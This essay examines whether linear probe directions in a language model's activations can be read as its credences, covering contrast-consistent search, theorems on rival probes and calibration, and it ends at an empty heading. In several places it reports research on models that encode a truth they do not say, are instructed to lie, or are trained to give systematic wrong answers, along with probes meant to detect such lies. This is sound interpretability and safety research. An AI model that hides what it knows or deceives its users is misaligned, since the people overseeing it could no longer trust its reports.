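# Which direction is the model's credence? Indeterminacy of interpretation and eligibility constraints on probe directions

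## Activations, probes and degrees of belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Since at least 2022, researchers have searched these numbers for the model's degrees of belief. They want a quantity that relates to the sentence "Paris is in France" roughly as a person's confidence relates to the thought that Paris is in France. Much of this work looks for a single direction in the space of intermediate states, on the reasoning that if positions along a direction behave like probabilities, that direction may carry the model's estimate of what is true. The project takes its tools from machine learning and its account of degrees of belief from philosophy, and it has inherited difficulties from both.

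### From text to a score

The model first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A long sequence of layers then revises these vectors. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", for example, the vector for "Orleans" takes up information from the vector for "New". A small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A good model will give "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a low one.

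An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so each is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show what researchers do with them. Suppose that "Paris is in France" produces the activation h = (1.5, 0.5) at its last token in some middle layer, and "Paris is in Spain" produces h = (−0.5, 1.0). A direction is a vector in the same space, say w = (2, −1). To find how far an activation lies along it, multiply the matching entries and add the products, an operation with the symbol w·h. For the sentence about France this gives 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and for the sentence about Spain 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × 1.0 = −2. (Strictly, these are distances along w multiplied by w's length.)

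A linear probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that turns this one number into a score between 0 and 1. It adds a constant b and applies the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With b = −0.5, the sentence about France scores sigmoid(2.0) = 0.88 and the sentence about Spain scores sigmoid(−2.5) = 0.08. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change its score. For example, if the first activation moves from (1.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5), w·h is still 2.5, so the score is still 0.88.

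Researchers usually choose w and b by fitting them to labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's behaviour, uses the standard method. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, records the activation at the last token, and fits a probe at every layer to separate correct from incorrect answers. It then keeps the layer where the probe does best on separate development data. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activation contains information about correctness that a linear function can extract, but this does not yet show that the score is the model's degree of belief.

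### Credence and the laws of probability

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is true or false; two sentences in different languages can express the same one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a person who has credence 0.25 that it will rain today. Such a person need not have any opinion about probabilities. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France.

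Credences can fit together well or badly. Suppose a train will be early, on time or late, and a traveller's credences in these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the standard norm for such a case: credences in the separate possibilities are never negative, they sum to one, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The traveller's credence that the train will not be late should therefore be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Three laws follow, for any propositions A and B:

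- Range: P(A) lies between 0 and 1.
- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Negation consistency is only one part of coherence, and a fairly weak one. A second traveller might have credence 0.6 that the train will be early and 0.4 that it will not, and also 0.6 that it will be late and 0.4 that it will not. Each pair sums to one, but additivity would put the credence in "early or late" at 1.2, above the maximum of 1.

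### Why anyone would look inside

A person's choices can be used to measure their credences. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true reveals that they think P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this method doesn't work on a language model, which cannot collect the dollar and may have no use for it. However, researchers have complete access to the network's internal numbers, and can record them, alter them and rerun the network.

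Researchers also have reasons to distrust a model's statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters fail to notice. Either way, the network might encode the right answer and output a wrong one. *Structured but Silent* (2026) collects several findings of this sort. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides a particularly clear example. A small model was given 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model output YES every time, yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly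 chosen valid conclusion outscored a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time.

The model's verdict could also be partly recovered from its output probabilities, without a probe. Villuri and colleagues compared the logits for YES and NO, and the difference between them ranked valid above invalid with an AUC of 0.89. The YES logit was always larger, but one fitted correction to the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The experiment therefore gives a strong reason to look beyond a model's words, but a weaker one to look beyond its output probabilities.

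A model's output probabilities can't simply be taken as its credences, because they are probabilities of tokens, and credences attach to propositions. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) try several ways to derive credences from token probabilities and find fault with each. Their recurring example is the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?". A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.54, "Sure" 0.06 and "No" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens.

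- The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.54, but this leaves out "Sure", which means the same.
- Adding up the affirmative tokens gives 0.60. The negative tokens get 0.20, and the two do not sum to one, because some probability goes to tokens like "triangle".
- Dividing the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and now the sums come out right by construction.

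Keeling and Street reject even the last of these, because it ignores "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the proposition, and because its result can change with the wording. For example, "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" may give a different figure.

Hofweber and colleagues defend essentially the same ratio. They deliberately leave out hedged answers, arguing that "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state, and that only the assent should count. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about hedges, but it doesn't address the one about rewording. They also concede that the ratio captures only what they call revealed belief and would fail for a model that could lie, which is the case where knowing its credences would be most valuable.

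Researchers still disagree about whether models have credences at all. Keeling and Street judge the evidence inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief is a state whose function is to be true, and that the states of a model trained only to predict text have a different function, though training for truthfulness could change that. Herrmann and Levinstein give more weight to what a state does than to what the training was for. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. On their view, a model has something belief-like if it internally marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to determine its output.

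### Contrast-consistent search

Labelled examples are a poor guide to what the model has encoded, since the labels record what people think. Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts with contrast pairs, each made by completing a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes", which gives the text x+, and once with "No", which gives x−. One of the two texts is true, and CCS can be applied without knowing which.

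The activations for x+ and x− differ both because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters here. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. If the "Yes" activations cluster around (5, 1) and the "No" activations around (−5, 1), normalising centres both clusters on the origin, so a probe can no longer use their centres to separate them.

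A linear probe then scores both members of the pair, and an optimiser adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is small when the two scores sum to one, as the negation law requires. The second is small when at least one of the scores is near zero. Take a probe that gives 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.3 to the "No" text. Its consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, its confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and its loss is 0.10. Other pairs of scores show why the method needs both terms:

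| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have zero loss without the confidence term, as would one that answered 0 to everything without the consistency term. The fourth row shows a problem for anyone who wants credences. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 obey the laws of probability, and a sensible believer might well have them, but CCS penalises them for falling short of certainty. Burns and colleagues wanted a classifier, and they left the calibration of its probabilities to later work.

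To answer a question, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) and outputs "Yes" if the average is above one half. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, give an average of 0.75. A probe that scores a pair 0.2 and 0.8 has exactly the same loss as one that scores it 0.8 and 0.2, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, which keeps any result from falling below 50%. They also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so their conjunction is false too, and the side on which the conjunction falls is the false side.

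Behind the method lay a hope about how networks represent things. Truth obeys consistency requirements, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to obey them, so that a search for consistency would tend to end at truth. The first results were encouraging. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews did about as well on unrelated tasks. When the researchers put a string of absurd answers in front of the question, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS held up. (Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may owe more to the strangeness of the input than to any falsehood in it.)

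CCS is now mainly of historical interest. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it scored 67%, 63% and 53% on three benchmarks, while a newer method that also uses no labels scored 77%, 91% and 68%. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took five datasets on which CCS did well and removed one term of the loss at a time, using a slightly modified confidence term. Probes trained for confidence alone still averaged between 81% and 100%, while those trained for consistency alone scored between 60% and 70%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS finds truth because of its consistency term.

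The idea behind CCS has outlasted the method, but it relies on the weak assumption that few properties behave as truth does under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein name others that respect negation about as well, such as being something that most Westerners believe, and a great many probes can achieve a low loss. Philosophers who asked how to work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch had already found a similar problem, since rival interpretations could fit all the evidence. A direction that passes the CCS test is therefore only a candidate for the model's credence. If many directions pass, something other than the test would have to make one of them the model's credence.

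## How many directions pass the coherence test

For any list of yes/no questions, and any way of answering them, some probe gives those answers and scores perfectly on the CCS test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, along with a related result for probes that score imperfectly. Their proofs allow any kind of probe, but a direction in activation space defines only a linear one, so the number of directions that pass depends partly on algebra and partly on what networks encode.

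### A perfect probe for every set of answers

The questions "Are cats mammals?", "Is Paris in Spain?" and "Is 7 a prime number?" each have two possible answers, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to answer all three. Each way is a labelling a, where a(q) = 1 means "yes" to question q and a(q) = 0 means "no". The correct labelling is (1, 0, 1).

Now pick any labelling, correct or not, and define a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each question the score p(x+) = a(q) and the "No" text the score p(x−) = 1 − a(q). The theorem is that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question as the labelling does. The proof only requires putting the two scores into the loss:

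- The consistency term is the square of p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)) = a − (1 − (1 − a)) = a − a = 0.
- The confidence term is the square of the smaller of a and 1 − a. Since a is either 0 or 1, the smaller is always 0.
- CCS answers by averaging p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Both equal a, so the average is a.

The loss is a sum of squares and can't fall below zero, so no probe does better. Here are the eight labellings of the three questions:

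| Cats are mammals | Paris is in Spain | 7 is prime | Correct answers | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |

The number of labellings doubles with each new question. Twenty questions have 1,048,576 of them, and every one has a probe with zero loss.

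Real probes end in a sigmoid, which never reaches 0 or 1, so their loss is never exactly zero. The companion theorem covers these intermediate scores, using a slightly modified loss. The original confidence term rewards a score near 0 but not a score near 1, so a probe that must give every text the same score does best with 0.4, although one would expect the optimum to be symmetric around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues make the term symmetric by squaring the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−).

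With this loss, start from any probe and choose any labelling. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the labelling's, replace both of its scores for that question by one minus the score. The altered probe gives the labelling's answers, and its loss is exactly what it was before. Suppose, for example, that a trained probe scores the question about cats 0.8 and 0.3:

| | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Symmetrised confidence term | Loss | Answer |
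|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| After | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

The same holds for any scores. The consistency term is the square of p(x+) + p(x−) − 1, and the replacement only reverses the sign of that expression. In the confidence term, the replacement only reorders the four numbers, so the smallest is unchanged. The average that determines the answer goes from m to 1 − m, which reverses the answer unless m is exactly one half. Each question contributes separately to the total, so reversing any selection of answers leaves the loss unchanged, and a probe trained on the three questions has seven alternatives with the same loss. Under the original, asymmetric loss, the false answer about cats would even have done better than the true one, at 0.05 against 0.10.

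### What a single direction can express

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems show that the rival probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added that the burden of proof should fall on CCS's defenders, because nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge and not many other things as well. That seems right, but one can also work out how much the restriction to linear probes helps.

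Consistency is a weak constraint on a direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reduces it to a linear equation. Let h+ and h− be the normalised activations for the two members of a contrast pair, and set the probe's constant b to zero. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), the scores sigmoid(w·h+) and sigmoid(w·h−) sum to one exactly when w·(h+ + h−) = 0. Each contrast pair thus imposes one equation on the thousands of numbers in w. With 500 pairs and activations of 4,096 numbers, the directions that satisfy every equation fill a space of at least 3,596 dimensions.

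Confidence narrows this down, since most of those directions would give scores near one half. But a linear probe can still fit almost any labelling if there are few enough statements. For each question, choose a number t that is positive if the labelling says yes and negative if it says no, and look for a direction w with

w·h+ = t and w·h− = −t.

Any solution is perfectly consistent, and scaling up w pushes its scores towards 0 and 1, so its loss approaches zero. If the activations were linearly independent, a solution would exist for every choice of the numbers t. But normalisation makes the "Yes" activations average to zero, and the "No" activations too, so the numbers t must sum to zero over all the questions. The labelling (1, 0, 1) can meet this condition, for example with t = 1, −2 and 1, but (1, 1, 1) cannot, because its t values would all have to be positive.

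So if there are fewer statements than dimensions, and the activations have no linear relations beyond the two from normalisation, a linear probe can fit every labelling except the two constant ones. That leaves six of the eight labellings for the three questions, and 2ⁿ − 2 for n questions. Normalisation was meant to remove the constant labellings, since a probe that outputs yes for every question has only detected the word "Yes".

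The condition on the number of statements is realistic because, as Schouten and Bloem point out, researchers often train probes on fewer samples than the activations have dimensions. General position is more of an idealisation. Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a probe may need very large weights to fit an unusual labelling, and ordinary training tends not to produce such weights. Once there are more statements than dimensions, there are some labellings that no probe can fit.

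There is also no reason to expect a probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling in this way to extend it sensibly to new questions, unless the network itself encodes something that follows the labelling. Farquhar and colleagues introduced such a labelling by appending "banana" or "shed" to the questions at random, and CCS often produced a probe that identified the word. A commenter on their post found this puzzling because both members of a contrast pair contain the same word, so a probe for "banana" would give them the same score and fail the consistency test badly. The reply was that the probe must detect a combination, scoring high for "banana" with "Yes" and for "shed" with "No". No weighted sum of a "banana" feature and a "Yes" feature has that pattern, so a linear probe can detect it only if the network has already computed the combination and stored it along its own direction.

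The reply claimed that networks do this, based on visualisations that are not in the paper, and treated its wider occurrence as speculation. It would be strange for a network to represent such a combination for bananas, but truth has the same structure. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Is Paris in Spain? No" are both true because the ending matches the right answer. A normalisation that erased all such combinations would therefore erase truth along with the distractors.

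### Adding more laws of probability

CCS tests only negation. A fuller test of coherence would certainly rule out one well-known rival, the probe that swaps true and false and so replaces each credence P(A) with 1 − P(A). This probe satisfies the negation law as well as the original does. Other methods have the same ambiguity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) takes the difference between the activations of a true and a false sentence in each pair and finds the main axis of those differences. Swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't change the axis, so the method doesn't determine which end of the axis is "true".

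The conjunction "A and B" can't be more probable than A, since A is true whenever the conjunction is. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.7 in "A and B". Swapping each credence for one minus itself gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which makes the conjunction more probable than either of its parts. The swapped credences can be coherent only if the conjunction was exactly as probable as A and as B, which is rare for statements on different subjects.

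The other rivals are harder to remove. Let A be "cats are mammals" and B be "Paris is in Spain". These are logically independent, meaning that logic alone permits every combination of truth values. There are four combinations, and each determines the values of the compound statements:

| Case | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
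| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows obey every law of probability when read as credences. A probe that followed case 3 would assign probability 1 to the claims that Paris is in Spain and that cats are not mammals, and it would still pass every coherence test. The conjunction law reduces the possible labellings of A, B and "A and B" from the eight allowed by negation alone to these four. But it only constrains how the statements relate to each other, and doesn't determine whether A or B is true.

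Less confident credences add infinitely many more possibilities. For example, weighting the four cases 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and averaging the rows gives P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6, P(A and B) = 0.4 and P(A or B) = 0.9. These credences are coherent because the laws of probability are linear, so any weighted average of coherent credences is also coherent. Conversely, any coherent credences about A and B are a weighted average of the four rows, with the person's credences in the four cases as the weights. For n independent statements there are 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten statements, and every weighted average of those rows is coherent too.

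In 2023, a team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, added another condition, paraphrase invariance, which requires sentences with the same meaning to get about the same score. This doesn't reduce the number of labellings either, since any labelling can give all the paraphrases of a question the same answer. The team tested the method on models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully for "Alice". They trained probes on Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple direction computed from labels. Those settings gave negation consistency no weight, and including it made the results worse. The team considered the project largely unsuccessful.

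An actual network may contain very few of the coherent alternatives, and if so, one could list them and look for the right one. Burns had hoped for something like this. Farquhar and colleagues doubt it, because representing what different kinds of people believe would help a model predict their text, and those beliefs could be as coherent as the model's own. Their evidence is thin, however. They looked for cases in which CCS had clearly picked up the beliefs of people with a particular political stance, and found only inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They attributed this to the model's weakness or possibly a bug, and remained confident in the hypothesis.

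### Twenty directions at right angles

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) is the best-known attempt to count candidates experimentally. Roger used UnifiedQA, which is trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which is trained only to predict text. Burns and colleagues had also studied both models. He kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

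He first measured probes with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets they averaged about 75% accuracy. With hundreds of questions, choosing the better orientation would raise a probe that guesses at random only slightly above 50%, so the figure suggests that the difference between true and false texts affects a large part of activation space. Burns replied that CCS still did far better, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a result that fits those doubts. It compares a "knowledge direction", intended for detecting deception, with 1,000 directions built from balanced splits of the same questions, and none of them matched its score. This comparison replaced an earlier choice of random split that proved uninformative. The knowledge direction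 could still have many good rivals, because they may be rare among arbitrary directions but easy to find by searching.

Roger searched for directions that pass the coherence test by training a series of CCS probes over twenty rounds, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, following an idea of Nora Belrose's. Accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where removing the original direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the directions often worked as well, after their scale and constant were adjusted. If each of the twenty can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, candidate combinations.

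These candidates qualified mainly because they were accurate. On new questions, their CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. Such probes often rated both members of a pair as true, or both as false, and still answered correctly because they gave the right one a higher probability. Roger's twenty directions are therefore better evidence that many directions separate true from false than that many behave like coherent credences.

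Roger also removed a different direction, the difference between the average activation of the true texts and that of the false texts. Accuracy then fell to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels, whereas removing the CCS direction had almost no effect. Roger explains the contrast with a toy case in which every true text has the activation (1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1). The direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly, and so does the perpendicular direction (0, 1). Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) intact, but removing the difference of means, which points along (1, 1), moves every activation to the origin, so no direction can separate the texts. With twenty coordinates instead of two, there would be twenty perpendicular directions that separate the texts perfectly, all detecting the same difference.

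Burns replied that the important question was how many of the directions were functionally equivalent. If all twenty sorted texts into roughly the same true and false groups, he would count them as one. His best guess was that the two groups lie far apart in a high-dimensional space, which leaves room for many different boundaries between them. He thought the difference-of-means result suggested that there was functionally just one truth-like feature.

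That last inference is weaker than it looks, because removing the difference of means makes the true and false groups equal on average in every direction, however many features had distinguished them. Another commenter constructed data with two separate features, each an imperfect guide to the label, and found that the removal left no decent linear classifier there either. Two features can therefore disagree about individual statements, and the removal can still leave a linear classifier unable to use either one. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since a probe that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 91% of the time could disagree on as few as 1% of the questions or as many as 17%. Finding out whether Burns is right requires comparing how the probes classify each statement, including statements that weren't used to choose the probes.

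### Equivalent, divergent and conflicting directions

Two directions are functionally equivalent if their probes give the same verdicts on every statement of interest. They are divergent if they agree on every tested statement but disagree on others. They are conflicting if they disagree on the tested statements themselves and still do equally well by the test. In the toy case, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equivalent as long as every activation lies on the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If some later text has the activation (1, −1), one probe calls it true and the other calls it false, so they were divergent all along. (Equivalent directions may still give different scores, since agreement on verdicts says nothing about degrees of confidence.)

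Equivalent directions can look very different as vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a network uses to represent a feature and the direction that reads it off can be almost at right angles, but not if both vectors have lengths close to 1. A difference in vectors is therefore poor evidence of a difference in content. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, encountered this problem with the model Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes for a true/false task with different penalties on large weights, and every probe was right on 98% to 100% of its training examples. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler components, to list the 30 features that mattered most to each probe. As the penalty grew, the number of features a probe's list shared with the unpenalised probe's list fell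 from about 23 to 18 and then to 4. Agreement on the training examples doesn't settle whether these probes are equivalent or divergent.

Divergence is almost inevitable when there are fewer statements than dimensions. With 1,000 tested statements and 4,096 dimensions, a subspace of at least 3,096 dimensions is orthogonal to every tested activation. Adding any vector from that subspace to w leaves every test score unchanged but may change the scores of other statements. These changes could be harmless if no later activation has a component in the subspace.

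Experiments on recent models suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, with instructions to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations might have learned either. Jayabahu trained one probe under the prompt being tested and another under a different prompt. Both were right on every held-out conversation with an ally. On the same conversations with a rival, their AUCs for the true bit were 0.080 (almost perfectly reversed) and 0.986 (almost perfect). The two probes clearly diverge, but the case for calling either reading a belief is weaker because the prompt states the bit outright, so even the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input.

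Negation can produce the same reversal. Vicidomini found an axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B that separated true from false affirmative sentences with an AUC of 0.981 but had an AUC of only 0.079 on negated ones. Another direction reached 0.954 on the negated sentences. Vicidomini also reports the best recent evidence that truth has a simple representation. On 45 pairs of familiar facts, a single axis reached an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe using the whole activation, and adding a second coordinate did not improve the result. Even when a signal is concentrated along one axis, though, many other directions can detect it well enough to pass a test.

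Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3, a 2025 model, and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. They then placed long conversations before the questions, including one in which the model plays a spiritual guide who comes to claim divinity. After a conversation, the probes they had kept often did worse than chance, even on unrelated basic facts. The network may be partly responsible, since its activations also shift along the directions found by probes trained with labels. But the supervised probes stayed fairly reliable on general questions, so 90% accuracy on the original test was evidently not enough to select CCS directions that would keep agreeing with them.

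The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues describe conflicting directions, and trained probes sometimes conflict too. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points. On simple datasets, such as one about which country a city is in, accuracy barely varied. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it ranged from 49% to 90%, so the best and worst probes must have disagreed on at least 41% of the questions. Some of these probes may simply have had a higher loss. That explanation is less plausible for COPA, a dataset that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. There, Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's training with a direct calculation that ranks directions by how strongly they contrast the members of each pair. The top direction tracked whether the suggested event was pleasant or unpleasant, and gave the correct answer only 53% of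 the time. The second gave the correct answer 70% of the time and probably tracked truth.

More testing helps in only some of these cases. We can distinguish divergent directions by testing statements they classify differently, and adding contrast pairs makes it harder for a linear probe to fit an arbitrary labelling. But a direction for pleasantness will keep passing the consistency test however many COPA questions we add, as long as the two suggested events in each question differ in pleasantness.

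## From a position along a direction to a degree of belief

Suppose that further tests removed every rival and left a single direction. It would put the model's activations in order, but it would not yet give any statement a credence. A probe has to convert each position into a number between 0 and 1, and it can do this in many ways. In the earlier two-dimensional example, w·h was 2.5 for "Paris is in France" and −2 for "Paris is in Spain". The probe subtracted 0.5 and applied the sigmoid function. Someone else could choose a gentler slope, another offset or another curve and keep the same direction:

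| Conversion | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Original: sigmoid(w·h − 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Half the slope: sigmoid(0.5 w·h − 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Another offset: sigmoid(w·h − 2.5) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Another curve: ½ + arctan(w·h − 0.5)/π | 0.85 | 0.12 |

All four conversions rank France above Spain, and an AUC depends only on such rankings. A probe can therefore have an AUC of 0.98 and still give scores that are useless as degrees of belief. Yes/no verdicts also depend on the offset, so Villuri and colleagues could raise a model's accuracy just by moving the threshold.

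### What negation leaves open

The negation law does settle the offset. The two sigmoid scores of a contrast pair sum to one exactly when w·h+ + w·h− + 2b = 0. Normalised activations average to zero, so if the equation holds for every pair, b must be zero. But the slope remains free, since the equation still holds after we multiply w by any positive number. Doubling w turns a score p into

f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

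This squares the odds. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, so the new score is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. A score of 0.3 becomes about 0.16. The two new scores still sum to one, as f(p) and f(1 − p) do for any p, because they have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it.

Suppose that one of Ann, Ben and Cara has won a prize, and that the original probe gives each of them a score of 1/3. Rescaling changes each score to (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.2, so the three scores sum to 0.6 instead of 1. The score for "Ann or Ben won" rises from 2/3 to 0.8, although additivity requires 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The scores for a statement and its negation still sum to 1 (0.2 for "Ann won" and 0.8 for "Ann did not win"), so no test that uses only contrast pairs could detect the problem.

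Additivity fixes the scale if there are enough statements. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, and the statements "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on all lie at the same position along the direction. Each must get a degree of belief of 0.1, and "ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins" must get 0.3. Any other statement at the same position as "ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins" must then get 0.3 too, provided that the same curve converts position to degree of belief for all subjects. A lottery with a thousand tickets would fix every degree of belief to within a thousandth.

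With only a few statements, additivity can fail to fix the scale. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to "the train is on time", 0.3 to "late" and 0.1 to "early". The values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are also coherent. Both sets rank all the combinations, such as "early or late", in the same order, so an increasing curve can turn one set into the other. The lottery rules this curve out. If "late" has the same position as "ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins", the curve gives 0.2 to each of three groups of three tickets and 0.1 to the last ticket, which adds up to 0.7 instead of 1.

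### Why a low CCS loss is not a sign of coherence

CCS training produces a particular slope, but that slope doesn't reflect the model's confidence. A pair scored 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09. Doubling the slope makes the scores 0.84 and 0.16 and cuts the loss to 0.024, and doubling it again cuts the loss to about 0.001. As long as the pairs are consistent, a steeper probe always has a lower loss. Researchers limit the slope with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger used a standard setting of 0.01 and found that removing the penalty made the loss on new questions much worse. The slope of the finished probe, and therefore how confident the model appears, depends partly on a number the researcher chose.

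The loss can also be lower for incoherent scores than for coherent ones. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 obey the negation law but have a loss of 0.25. Scores of 0.4 and 0.4 violate it, and their loss is (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. For a probe that gives every text the same score p, the loss is

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1,

which is lowest at p = 0.4. (Roger's footnote has 2p² in place of 2p, a misprint that would move the minimum to about 0.61.) Yet 0.5 is the sensible score for someone who has no idea of the answers. It is even calibrated, since exactly one text in each pair is true.

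Confident probes have the same problem. If the higher of the two scores is fixed at a, the loss is lowest when the other is (1 − a)/2, half of what the negation law requires. If the higher score is 0.8, a lower score of 0.2 is coherent and gives a loss of 0.04, but an incoherent 0.1 gives only 0.02. The conflict disappears only when the higher score is 1. The symmetrical confidence term of Farquhar and colleagues doesn't help, because the incoherent pairs 0.4/0.4 and 0.6/0.6 then have a loss of 0.20, still lower than the 0.25 for the coherent pair 0.5/0.5. A test for coherence should drop the confidence term and add statements that test additivity.

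### Different degrees of belief behind the same choices

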